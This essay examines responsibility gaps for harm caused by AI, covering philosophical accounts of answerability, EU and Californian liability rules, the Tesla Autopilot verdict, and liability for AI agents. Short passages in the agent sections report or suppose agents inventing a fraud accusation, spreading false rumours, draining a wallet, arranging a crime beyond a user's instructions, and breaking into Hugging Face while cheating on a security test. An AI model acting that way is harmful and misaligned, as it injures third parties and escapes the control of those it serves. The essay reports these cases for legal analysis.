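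The volunteer must have been involved in developing or using the system. If a stranger apologised to Ana for her misdiagnosis, she might reasonably feel insulted, or suspect that he was drawing attention away from someone else. Kiener thinks volunteering is most valuable when it comes from people who were close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. The doctor who looked at Ana's scan was closest, though the developers may have had more influence on the result.

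One might object that if Ana badly needs an explanation and the doctor could easily give one, the doctor already has a duty to do so, without any declaration. Kiener replies that a need does not by itself create a duty. You do not owe your neighbour a fresh coat of paint on his house, however much he wants you to. This reply is less convincing when the need is serious and the help is easy to give. He argues more convincingly that a declaration makes a vague duty definite and lets the harmed person know whom to ask. Without one, if twenty people could explain the misdiagnosis, each may leave it to the others.

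Kiener claims to close only the gap in answerability. Someone would owe Ana an answer, but she would still have no one to blame, and the declaration would not by itself make anyone legally liable to compensate her.

### Developers, parents and truck drivers

At a family dinner, an angry child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. If they only criticised the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood what it means to be a parent. Yet they did not pour the gravy, and they may have brought the child up well.

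In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses this example to argue that developers *must* take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame for it. Other examples include the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by, an employee who apologises for pollution she had no direct part in, and a citizen ashamed of her country's war crimes. Each case involves "moral entanglement", meaning it is unclear where the person's agency ends and that of the child, dog, company or state begins.

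On this view, developers are entangled with even a system that learns, because they chose its training data, decided what to reward and judged when it was ready. They are also often best placed to anticipate and correct its failures. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a village for an insurgent compound and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. Goetze thinks that the developers, and the soldiers and politicians who deployed the drone, owe her family an apology, an account of what happened and, if possible, compensation. The developers might also have to change the drone, or stop making such weapons altogether. When a system has good effects, its developers are entitled to some credit, like the parents of an admirable child.

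Goetze holds that the duty is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. Applied to developers, this would oddly mean that an engineer who sees her job only as a way to pay the rent owes the girl's family less than a colleague who lives for his work, even if they wrote the same code. It seems fairer to ask what each contributed and can do now. The comparison with parents also suits some developers better than others, since someone who labelled images for a month did not shape the drone for years and cannot correct it afterwards.

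Goetze also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Goetze attributes the driver's entanglement to uncertainty about what he might have done differently, but uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. Even if a camera proved that he could not have saved the child, he would behave badly if he told the child's parents that the accident had nothing to do with him.

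### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers another explanation, which is that the driver is answerable before he volunteers for anything. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if they meet two conditions:

- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*, because it does not require fault. The driver owes the parents an answer because he hit their child and all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. He might say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. The parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

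Many philosophers would disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and there was nothing wrong with the driver's judgement. Kiener replies with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who has to cancel a trip to the beach, even for a good reason, should take his children tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians still applies after the accident and now requires the next best thing. Shrugging the accident off would show disrespect to the parents, which the driver can avoid by answering them.

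Unlike the father, who did not do what he had reason to do, the driver completely fulfilled his duty if that duty was to drive carefully. Kiener responds that the outcome still fell short of what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve. He presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. It explains why the driver's shrug seems worse than a bystander's, which a general duty to be kind does not explain.

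Many people can meet both conditions when AI causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, buys tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. If Carol had instead designed only a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not be answerable for the crash, because she would not have contributed to it.

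Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators may also have contributed. Kiener therefore concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. But making all of them answer is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Suppose 50 people contributed to the model at Ana's hospital. If each of the 200 patients it misdiagnosed in a year asked all 50 for an explanation, that would take 10,000 conversations.

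On this view, a person who volunteers was already answerable, and by volunteering she gives others permission to single her out. This avoids the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Choosing someone who has not volunteered need not be arbitrary. Kiener acknowledges that it may be appropriate to approach people with greater responsibility first, and a hospital could also choose whoever is best able to get information from the others.

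Answering for harm does not make anyone culpable. Kiener challenges those who still see a responsibility gap to explain why we would need blame if we had a fair and workable system for answering for harm. Blame may still be appropriate if someone's answers reveal a fault.

### Deciding who should do what

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did something that put the later situation beyond control and who expected to benefit from it personally. A taxi company owner who replaces the drivers with self-driving cars to save on wages would clearly meet both conditions.

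Gong maintains that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person. The managers of Ana's hospital are a difficult case, because they may have expected no benefit except fewer wrong diagnoses for their patients. If professional pride counts as a personal benefit, the condition excludes almost nobody who makes such a decision, but if it doesn't count, there may be nobody who meets the condition. Expecting to profit is also a better reason to make someone pay for a harm than to blame them for it, as with the producers that Marino and Tamburrini describe.

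*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* divides responsibility by task instead. In its main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but diagnostic software classifies it as benign. The software is more accurate than he is at diagnosing such tumours, and he defers to it. He does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. The paper identifies four gaps and suggests who should voluntarily fill them.

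| Gap | What someone needs to do | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Predict where the software will fail and prepare for it | Programmers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Explain how the software reached its diagnosis | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective accountability | Respond to harm that has already happened | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Programmers and their companies |

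When someone is harmed, people owe it partly to that person to prevent the same harm from happening again. After a New York hospital mistakenly sent home a 12-year-old boy who then died of sepsis, it introduced new checks on discharging patients. The paper argues that these checks were a way of making amends to the boy and his family as well as of protecting others. Software that nobody can interpret makes such amends harder, because programmers may be unable to tell why it missed a particular tumour.

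The paper describes taking on these tasks as "forced supererogation", a term it borrows from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. On this view, taking them on is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong, but someone who refuses does not deserve blame. This is hard to accept, because if the radiologist knows that he should speak to the patient's family, and could easily do so, he has no excuse for refusing. He can be blameless for the misdiagnosis and still be at fault for how he treats the family afterwards. It is simpler to say, as Kiener later argues, that he has a duty to answer them.

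Dividing the work is still a good idea. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the debate about AI has focused on who authored an action and is liable for it, but that responsibility also includes a duty of care for particular tasks. The radiologist can speak to the family but cannot retrain the software, so making him responsible for everything would leave part of the work undone.

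### When no one volunteers

Champagne and Tonkens treat a lack of volunteers to take responsibility for a machine as a reason not to deploy it. That rule is sensible for a weapon that might massacre prisoners but worse for a diagnostic model, because patients would suffer more errors while the hospital waited for someone to come forward. The rule also does nothing for people whom a machine has already harmed.

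Kiener concedes that there may be no volunteer. He argues that people can have a duty to step forward when the harm is severe and nobody else could respond meaningfully, but they might ignore that duty. He therefore suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. A doctor who needs the work may have little choice but to accept this condition, but the same is true of most duties at work. The condition is also far easier to justify than the commander's blank check, because the doctor agrees only to answer questions, not to go to prison for something she could not prevent.

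On Goetze's account and Kiener's later one, the duty exists even if no one volunteers for it, but people still have to act on it. Goetze notes that computing associations rarely censure their members and that expelled members can keep working in the field, whereas a doctor found guilty of malpractice may not. An employer can do more by stating who will contact the people harmed, and how soon.

### Whether answering without fault is unfair or empty

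Meeting a grieving family is a burden, but a blameless doctor can reasonably be expected to bear it. She may be treated unfairly afterwards, though. If the hospital treats her apology as a confession, or sends her to every such meeting while the managers stay away, she becomes a moral crumple zone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that nobody should bear the whole burden alone, and that everyone involved knowingly accepted the gaps when they chose to build or use the software. This reply works only if the company and the hospital do their share, and it is weaker for a junior doctor who had no say in buying the software.

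The paper also suggests that people can say "it was my fault" to accept blame they don't believe they deserve. This is bad advice for a doctor, because the family would probably conclude that she had been careless and might never ask about the software or the decision to buy it. She can instead truthfully say that she relied on software that is usually right, that it was wrong this time, and that she is sorry.

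Whoever answers for harm should be able to get information from the other people involved and put a proposed change before someone with the authority to make it. Otherwise, even a truthful answer gives the people harmed little more than politeness. For example, a company could pay someone to apologise for all its products without letting him speak to the engineers. He would have nothing to explain and no power to prevent the next accident.

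Ana may want someone to blame, and a good answer will disappoint her if everyone was careful. But she cannot know whether they were until someone answers her questions. She might learn, for example, that nobody compared the model's results on old and new scanners, in which case someone may be to blame.

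## How the law assigns liability for harm by AI systems

If Ana loses a year's wages and needs harsher treatment because her cancer was missed, she may need money as well as an explanation. To get compensation, she normally has to show that a particular person or company is liable, though she doesn't always have to show that anyone was to blame.

### What each kind of claim requires

Negligence is the form of liability closest to culpability. People are liable for negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm as a result. To decide whether a defendant fell short, courts compare them with a reasonable person in the same position. Negligence keeps the control condition, because the claim concerns the defendant's own conduct, and the epistemic condition, because it considers what the defendant should have known.

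In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test for when omitting a precaution is careless:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. In the version of Ana's case with the unreliable old scanner, leaving that scanner's 500 patients to the doctors would prevent about 75 misdiagnoses a year. If each misdiagnosis costs a patient $50,000 on average, the expected loss is $3.75 million. The hospital was careless to omit the comparison and the doctors' extra work unless they would have cost more than that. In the version where nobody skipped a worthwhile test, Ana would lose a negligence claim because nobody was careless, which is also why she has no one to blame.

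Other kinds of claim don't require proof that the defendant was careless. Under traditional common law, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. A courier company must pay if its driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

| Kind of liability | What the injured person must show | Control the defendant needs | Knowledge the defendant needs |
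|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused the harm | Over their own conduct | What a reasonable person would have foreseen |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Over the product when sold, and sometimes later | Often none, though some rules excuse defects that nobody could have discovered |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | That the activity caused the harm | Over whether to engage in it | None about the particular accident |
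| Liability for another's acts | A wrong by, for example, an employee at work | Authority over the person, not over the act | None |

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, observe that every one of these mechanisms assumes some degree of control, an assumption that AI can weaken. AI also creates a technical difficulty for liability for another's acts, which normally requires that the other party did something wrong. As Solicitors Journal explains, only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages, and an AI system is not one. Under product liability, a defect may be hard to find when a system causes damage while working as its maker intended. Custers and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands by itself to avoid a passenger plane and damages something on the ground.

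Custers and colleagues identify four ways liability can be misplaced. No one may be liable, or the law may single out whoever was nearest. Several parties may each escape by blaming the others, or each may escape by relying on whichever set of rules suits it. They propose presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. They would also recognise partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem that someone else must fix. Such a duty could apply to the manager who bought a clinic full of old scanners, who could at least have told the engineer about the purchase. They admit that their approach might discourage innovation.

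### The European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It covers products that come onto the market after December 8, 2026, so two copies of the same diagnostic software could fall under different rules if only one came onto the market after that date.

The new directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale.

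This changes the position of the manufacturer in Matthias's examples. Suppose a modern robot dog learns to gallop and injures a child. The manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the sale. But it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. Such a manufacturer can therefore no longer avoid liability merely by showing that the dog learned to gallop after it left the factory.

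The epistemic condition still applies in part, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than proving that its own engineers did not know about it. Countries may remove this defence for particular products if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

For someone like Ana, the rules on evidence may matter most. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the software company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The company can try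 to rebut any of these presumptions.

Other provisions deal with the problem of many hands. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to settle their shares. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. If she cannot identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. These provisions do not establish who was to blame, but they leave fewer parties able to send her to someone else.

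Ana could still lose. The manufacturer can be liable without being at fault, but only if the model is defective. Because the model makes fewer errors than doctors do, a court might decide that it is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and so not defective. Her case would be much stronger if the model got 20% of scans from an old scanner wrong and the manufacturer had said nothing about it.

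The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The executive stranded on the 34th floor by Matthias's elevator lost money, and the hiring software rejected April because of her race and gender, but neither suffered any of these harms. They would need some other claim, such as one for discrimination in April's case.

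The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties in advance. Developers who put a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. The Act can still help her indirectly, because under the product liability directive courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

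The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 text applies the high-risk duties to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On either timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to a diagnostic model like the one at Ana's hospital.

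The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue careless deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. If Ana sues the hospital rather than the software company, she therefore depends on her own country's negligence law.

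### California's rule about autonomy

California has dealt with Matthias's argument more directly. Under Assembly Bill 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego, a supporter wrote that the bill clarified what even its opponents agreed should be the law.

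The rule changes less than it seems to, because the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people. Although a company cannot argue that its software acted on its own, it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the software did, which is close to what Matthias meant.

The strength of a defendant's argument that the harm was unforeseeable depends on how precisely the defendant had to foresee it. Courts in negligence cases usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the argument would probably not help the makers of the galloping robot dog. It would be stronger for a developer whose system harmed someone in an entirely new way, and AB 316 would not bar it.

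The law also does not determine how to divide responsibility. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that rejecting autonomy as an excuse does not make every harm the act of a single party. A user, a deployer and a developer could all lose that defence and still disagree about who should pay.

### Dividing the damages for a Tesla crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

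McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. There was also evidence that Tesla's existing safeguard was weak. A driver who ignored warnings could be locked out of Autopilot, but only until he shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had been locked out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on that drive.

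In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett explains. It valued the losses at $129 million. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It also awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

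| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for both claims | $129.00 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200.00 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.57 million |

Tesla therefore owed far more than McGee's share, even though the jury held McGee mainly responsible. The percentages divide only the compensation. The punitive damages are the closest thing in the table to a measure of blame.

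The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

The appeal is partly about what Tesla could fairly have done differently. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also have made cars stop for no reason. These are serious arguments about the braking, but they are weaker on the lockout, which Tesla could have made longer without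 new technology.

The other dispute is over how to calculate Florida's limit on punitive damages. Tesla maintains that the limit is three times the compensation awarded against the company itself. That compensation is $42.57 million, so the limit would be $127.71 million and the total would fall to about $170 million. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's reading if the court does not overturn the verdict altogether. If the limit were three times the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand. McGee's share of the fault, which already reduced the compensation Tesla owes, may therefore reduce the punitive damages too.

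Under Europe's new directive, another party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. A court applying it to the same findings would have held Tesla liable for the whole $129 million, though Tesla could perhaps have recovered some of it from McGee. European courts usually award much less for such losses, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. Still, if a driver cannot pay, the manufacturer bears the loss under the directive, while the victims bear it in Florida.

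### Agents that act for a user

Someone using an AI agent may have less chance to prevent harm than a driver, who can see the road. Suppose Dev tells an agent to recover a deposit from his former landlord, and the agent emails the landlord's employer with an invented accusation of fraud. Dev did not ask for this, and the agent's developer has never heard of Dev or his landlord. If Dev had hired a human debt collector who did the same thing, the landlord could have sued the collector, but he cannot sue the software.

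The landlord could try to show that Dev was careless to give an agent access to his email and ignore what it sent, or that the developer should have designed it not to make false accusations. He could also try agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, but that would be difficult. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense. Some scholars would apply the doctrine by degrees, with a stronger case for it the more autonomous the AI agent is.

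Courts have readily held companies liable for what AI systems deployed under the companies' own names tell users. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recounts Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, notes that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

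Cases with more parties are less settled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination suit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers, so both the vendor and the employers could be liable. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. That case is on appeal.

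Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025) concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional legal principles. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by Just Security in December, that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the old principles suit some cases better than others. They work well for Air Canada's chatbot because the airline chose it, ran it and profited from it, but they work badly for Dev's agent because he chose the goal, the developer shaped the behaviour, and neither chose the lie. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, which makes the dispute more important.

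Liability is even harder to assign when several AI agents work together. Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 has no rule for dividing liability among developers whose agents combined without anyone's direct approval. One of her suggestions is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. This seems a good starting point, since that developer is likely to have the best records of what each agent did.

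### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose sorting AI agents the way medieval English law sorted animals. Their two scales are how dangerous an agent is and how far it answers to an identifiable person or company, which they call domestication. The examples in the table come from Weinstock's interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

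| | Someone is in charge of it | No one is in charge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares AI systems to animals. The owners of a Pomeranian and a pit bull are both liable if their dog bites someone, but the pit bull's owner needs closer regulation. Among wild animals, medieval people tolerated foxes but killed wolves. Weinstock would prefer to tame the AI systems that resemble wolves. For example, a bank's website could refuse any agent that carries nothing to identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also raises the possibility of giving agents a legal status like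 a company's, so that people could sue the agents themselves.

The collar is the best part of the proposal because it would give owners to many agents that would otherwise be treated like foxes and wolves. But comparing ownerless agents to wild animals makes them seem more natural than they are. Wolves breed without human help, whereas a person starts every AI agent or starts the agent that created it. Someone was running the agent that attacked the programmer, and that person was responsible for it even though nobody could identify them for more than a week.

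Farrar's example of a wolf-like AI is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. But everyone knew whose agents they were, so they were more like wolves that had escaped from a private zoo than wild wolves, and the keeper of an escaped wolf has traditionally been liable without fault. Applying that rule to AI would discourage people from releasing dangerous agents without a collar. The rule would not help if the keeper had vanished or had no money, and Weinstock is right that long chains of agents could make keepers very hard to trace.

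Suing an AI agent would help an injured person only if the agent had its own money or insurance. Otherwise, giving the agent legal status would mainly protect the people who set it up.

Criminal law has a larger gap, because serious crimes usually require intent. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. The user did not intend the crime, and a hired courier may not know what is in the package. Krook would punish users and hired workers for ignoring risks that are common knowledge, and make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Punishing a courier for honest ignorance would repeat the mistake of blaming whoever was nearest to the harm, so the rule would have to cover only risks that a courier could realistically be expected to notice.

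### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI in a case that could test how far a developer is liable for what its model does. PYMNTS describes it as a product liability and negligence case, and such cases can rest on a defective design, inadequate safeguards or a failure to warn users.

A claim about missing warnings largely avoids Matthias's problem. A developer may be unable to predict a particular answer, but it knows what it told users and can know how often its tests produced dangerous answers. A design claim is harder to prove, because the state would probably have to show that a feasible change would have made the model safer, much as the plaintiffs did with Autopilot. Even if Florida wins, people harmed may need to sue for themselves, because a state can win penalties or a change in the product without winning compensation for each of them.

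### What payment can and cannot do

Liability can make organisations more careful even when no one is culpable, but the incentives it creates depend on whether it applies equally to errors by people and by machines. Suppose every misdiagnosis at Ana's hospital costs a patient $50,000, and the hospital must cover that cost regardless of fault. The hospital would pay $25 million a year for the 500 errors made by doctors, but only $10 million for the 200 made by the model, so it would have a strong reason to adopt the model.

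Now suppose the hospital pays for all the model's errors but only for the doctors' errors that were careless, say one in five. The doctors' errors cost it $5 million and the model's still cost $10 million. The hospital would save $5 million a year by keeping the doctors, but 300 more patients would get a wrong diagnosis. This is the best version of the business groups' complaint in the Tesla case. It supports compensating victims of doctors' and machines' errors on the same terms, but not necessarily compensating fewer people.

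A no-fault fund could pay Ana without requiring her to prove a defect. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* summarises a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers such funds alongside ordinary lawsuits and immunity for companies that take agreed precautions. A fund that paid $50,000 to each of the 200 patients would cost $1,000 for each of the hospital's 10,000 patients. Each hospital's fee should rise and fall with its number of claims, because hospitals that paid a flat fee would not save money by making fewer errors.

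Liability also deters less when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Fear of lawsuits would give it reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the risk justifies. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate losses, but regulators would have to prevent the largest ones because nobody could pay for them afterwards.

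Even full payment does not resolve all of Ana's complaint. Where liability does not depend on fault, the payment does not show that anyone was culpable. Compensation also does not punish a guilty person, which some people may want.

Explanations come mostly as a by-product of litigation, and a settlement can end a case before anyone gives one. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in the Florida case had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million. That settlement would have given them more than Tesla's eventual share of the compensation, but no jury would have heard the evidence about Autopilot or decided whether the car was defective.

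## Whether every responsibility gap can or should be closed

A fund could pay Ana and a doctor could answer her questions, but if everyone was careful, she would still have nobody to blame. Some writers argue that no set of rules could assign all the responsibility for certain systems. Others think a gap may do little harm, or even be good.

### A proof that some responsibility belongs to no one

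In *The Accountability Horizon*, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga describe groups of people and AI agents whose members influence what other members do. They prove, under certain assumptions, that for some of these groups no way of dividing responsibility among the members satisfies four rules.

The proof applies only if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In one hypothetical example, a diagnostic model passes its results to a treatment model, which advises a doctor, who enters new findings into the diagnostic model. If the doctor entered nothing into the diagnostic model, there would be no loop, and the proof would not apply, however autonomous the models were.

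An AI agent's autonomy is defined here as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does something its human supervisor would not have approved. The second is how little one can infer about the agent's beliefs from the supervisor's. The treatment model scores 0.25 and 0.70, so its autonomy is 0.175. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 and 0.85, so its autonomy is 0.255. The proof uses the lowest autonomy in the loop, Λ, which is 0.175.

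In the rules below, *s* is a member's share of the responsibility for a type of outcome, *e* is the effect of the member's action on that outcome, and *f* is the probability the member could have assigned to the outcome beforehand, given what it knew.

| Rule | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not affect | *s* > 0 only if *e* > 0 |
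| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome | *s* ≤ *f* |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member has a share of some minimum size, *t* | *s* ≥ *t* for at least one member |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | The sum of all *s* is 1 |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of a loop respond to one another. Attributability gives everyone outside the loop a share of zero.
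2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because the AI agents act partly on their own initiative and on beliefs that others cannot see.
3. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no division works if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1.

Rearranging this gives the condition under which the rules conflict:

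$$\Lambda > 1-\frac{1}{|C_{\min}|}$$

Here |*C*min| is the number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop that contains both. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. The proof is doubtful for a loop of two, because the AI agent does not have to guess its own beliefs.

The medical example is far below its threshold. A hypothetical trading system, whose smallest loop has three members and whose Λ is 0.621, is closer to its own. Each member can take on at most 1 − 0.621 = 0.379 of the responsibility, so the three together can take on up to about 1.14, which is enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can take on only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.

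Tibebu and Shemtaga then generated 3,000 random groups of five people and five AI agents, 1,000 at each of three densities of connections. Every group with such a loop had unassigned responsibility if its Λ was above its threshold and none if it was below. They calculated the unassigned part as 1 − |*C*min|(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold, so the test shows only that their program does the arithmetic correctly. As they acknowledge, it does not show that any real system fits the model. Showing that would require measuring the autonomy of AI agents in use.

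### What the proof leaves open

The foreseeability rule, which caps a person's share of responsibility for an outcome at the probability they could have given it beforehand, is too strict. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The man could have foreseen the death with a probability of only one in six, so the rule caps his responsibility at one sixth. Nobody else took part, so the other five sixths would belong to no one. Yet there is surely no responsibility gap in this case, which doesn't even involve AI. The rule also rewards ignorance, because an engineer who never tests her software can foresee less of what it will do.

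The proof applies attributability in a way that excludes many of the people an investigator would want to question. In Tempe, Vasquez and the software might count as a loop of two. The managers who removed the second operator were outside that loop, so they would get no share of the responsibility. The proof assumes that outsiders have no effect on the outcomes in question, but this assumption fails if anything they do affects the loop, as decisions about its design do.

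Software can also be assigned a share of the responsibility. In the medical example, the doctor can bear at most 0.825 of it, so at least 0.175 falls to the two models. If machines cannot be responsible, as most philosophers think, that share belongs to no one, even though this case is far below the threshold.

Larger loops have higher thresholds because more members can each take a small share; a loop of ten, for example, has a threshold of 0.9. Yet the problem of many hands usually gets worse as more people take part. Non-vacuity guards against this only if the minimum share is fairly large. A minimum of 0.25, for instance, lowers the threshold for a loop of five from 0.8 to 0.75.

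Societies also don't have to divide responsibility among individuals in shares that add up to one. The EU's product liability directive, for example, can make each of several companies liable for the full amount. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

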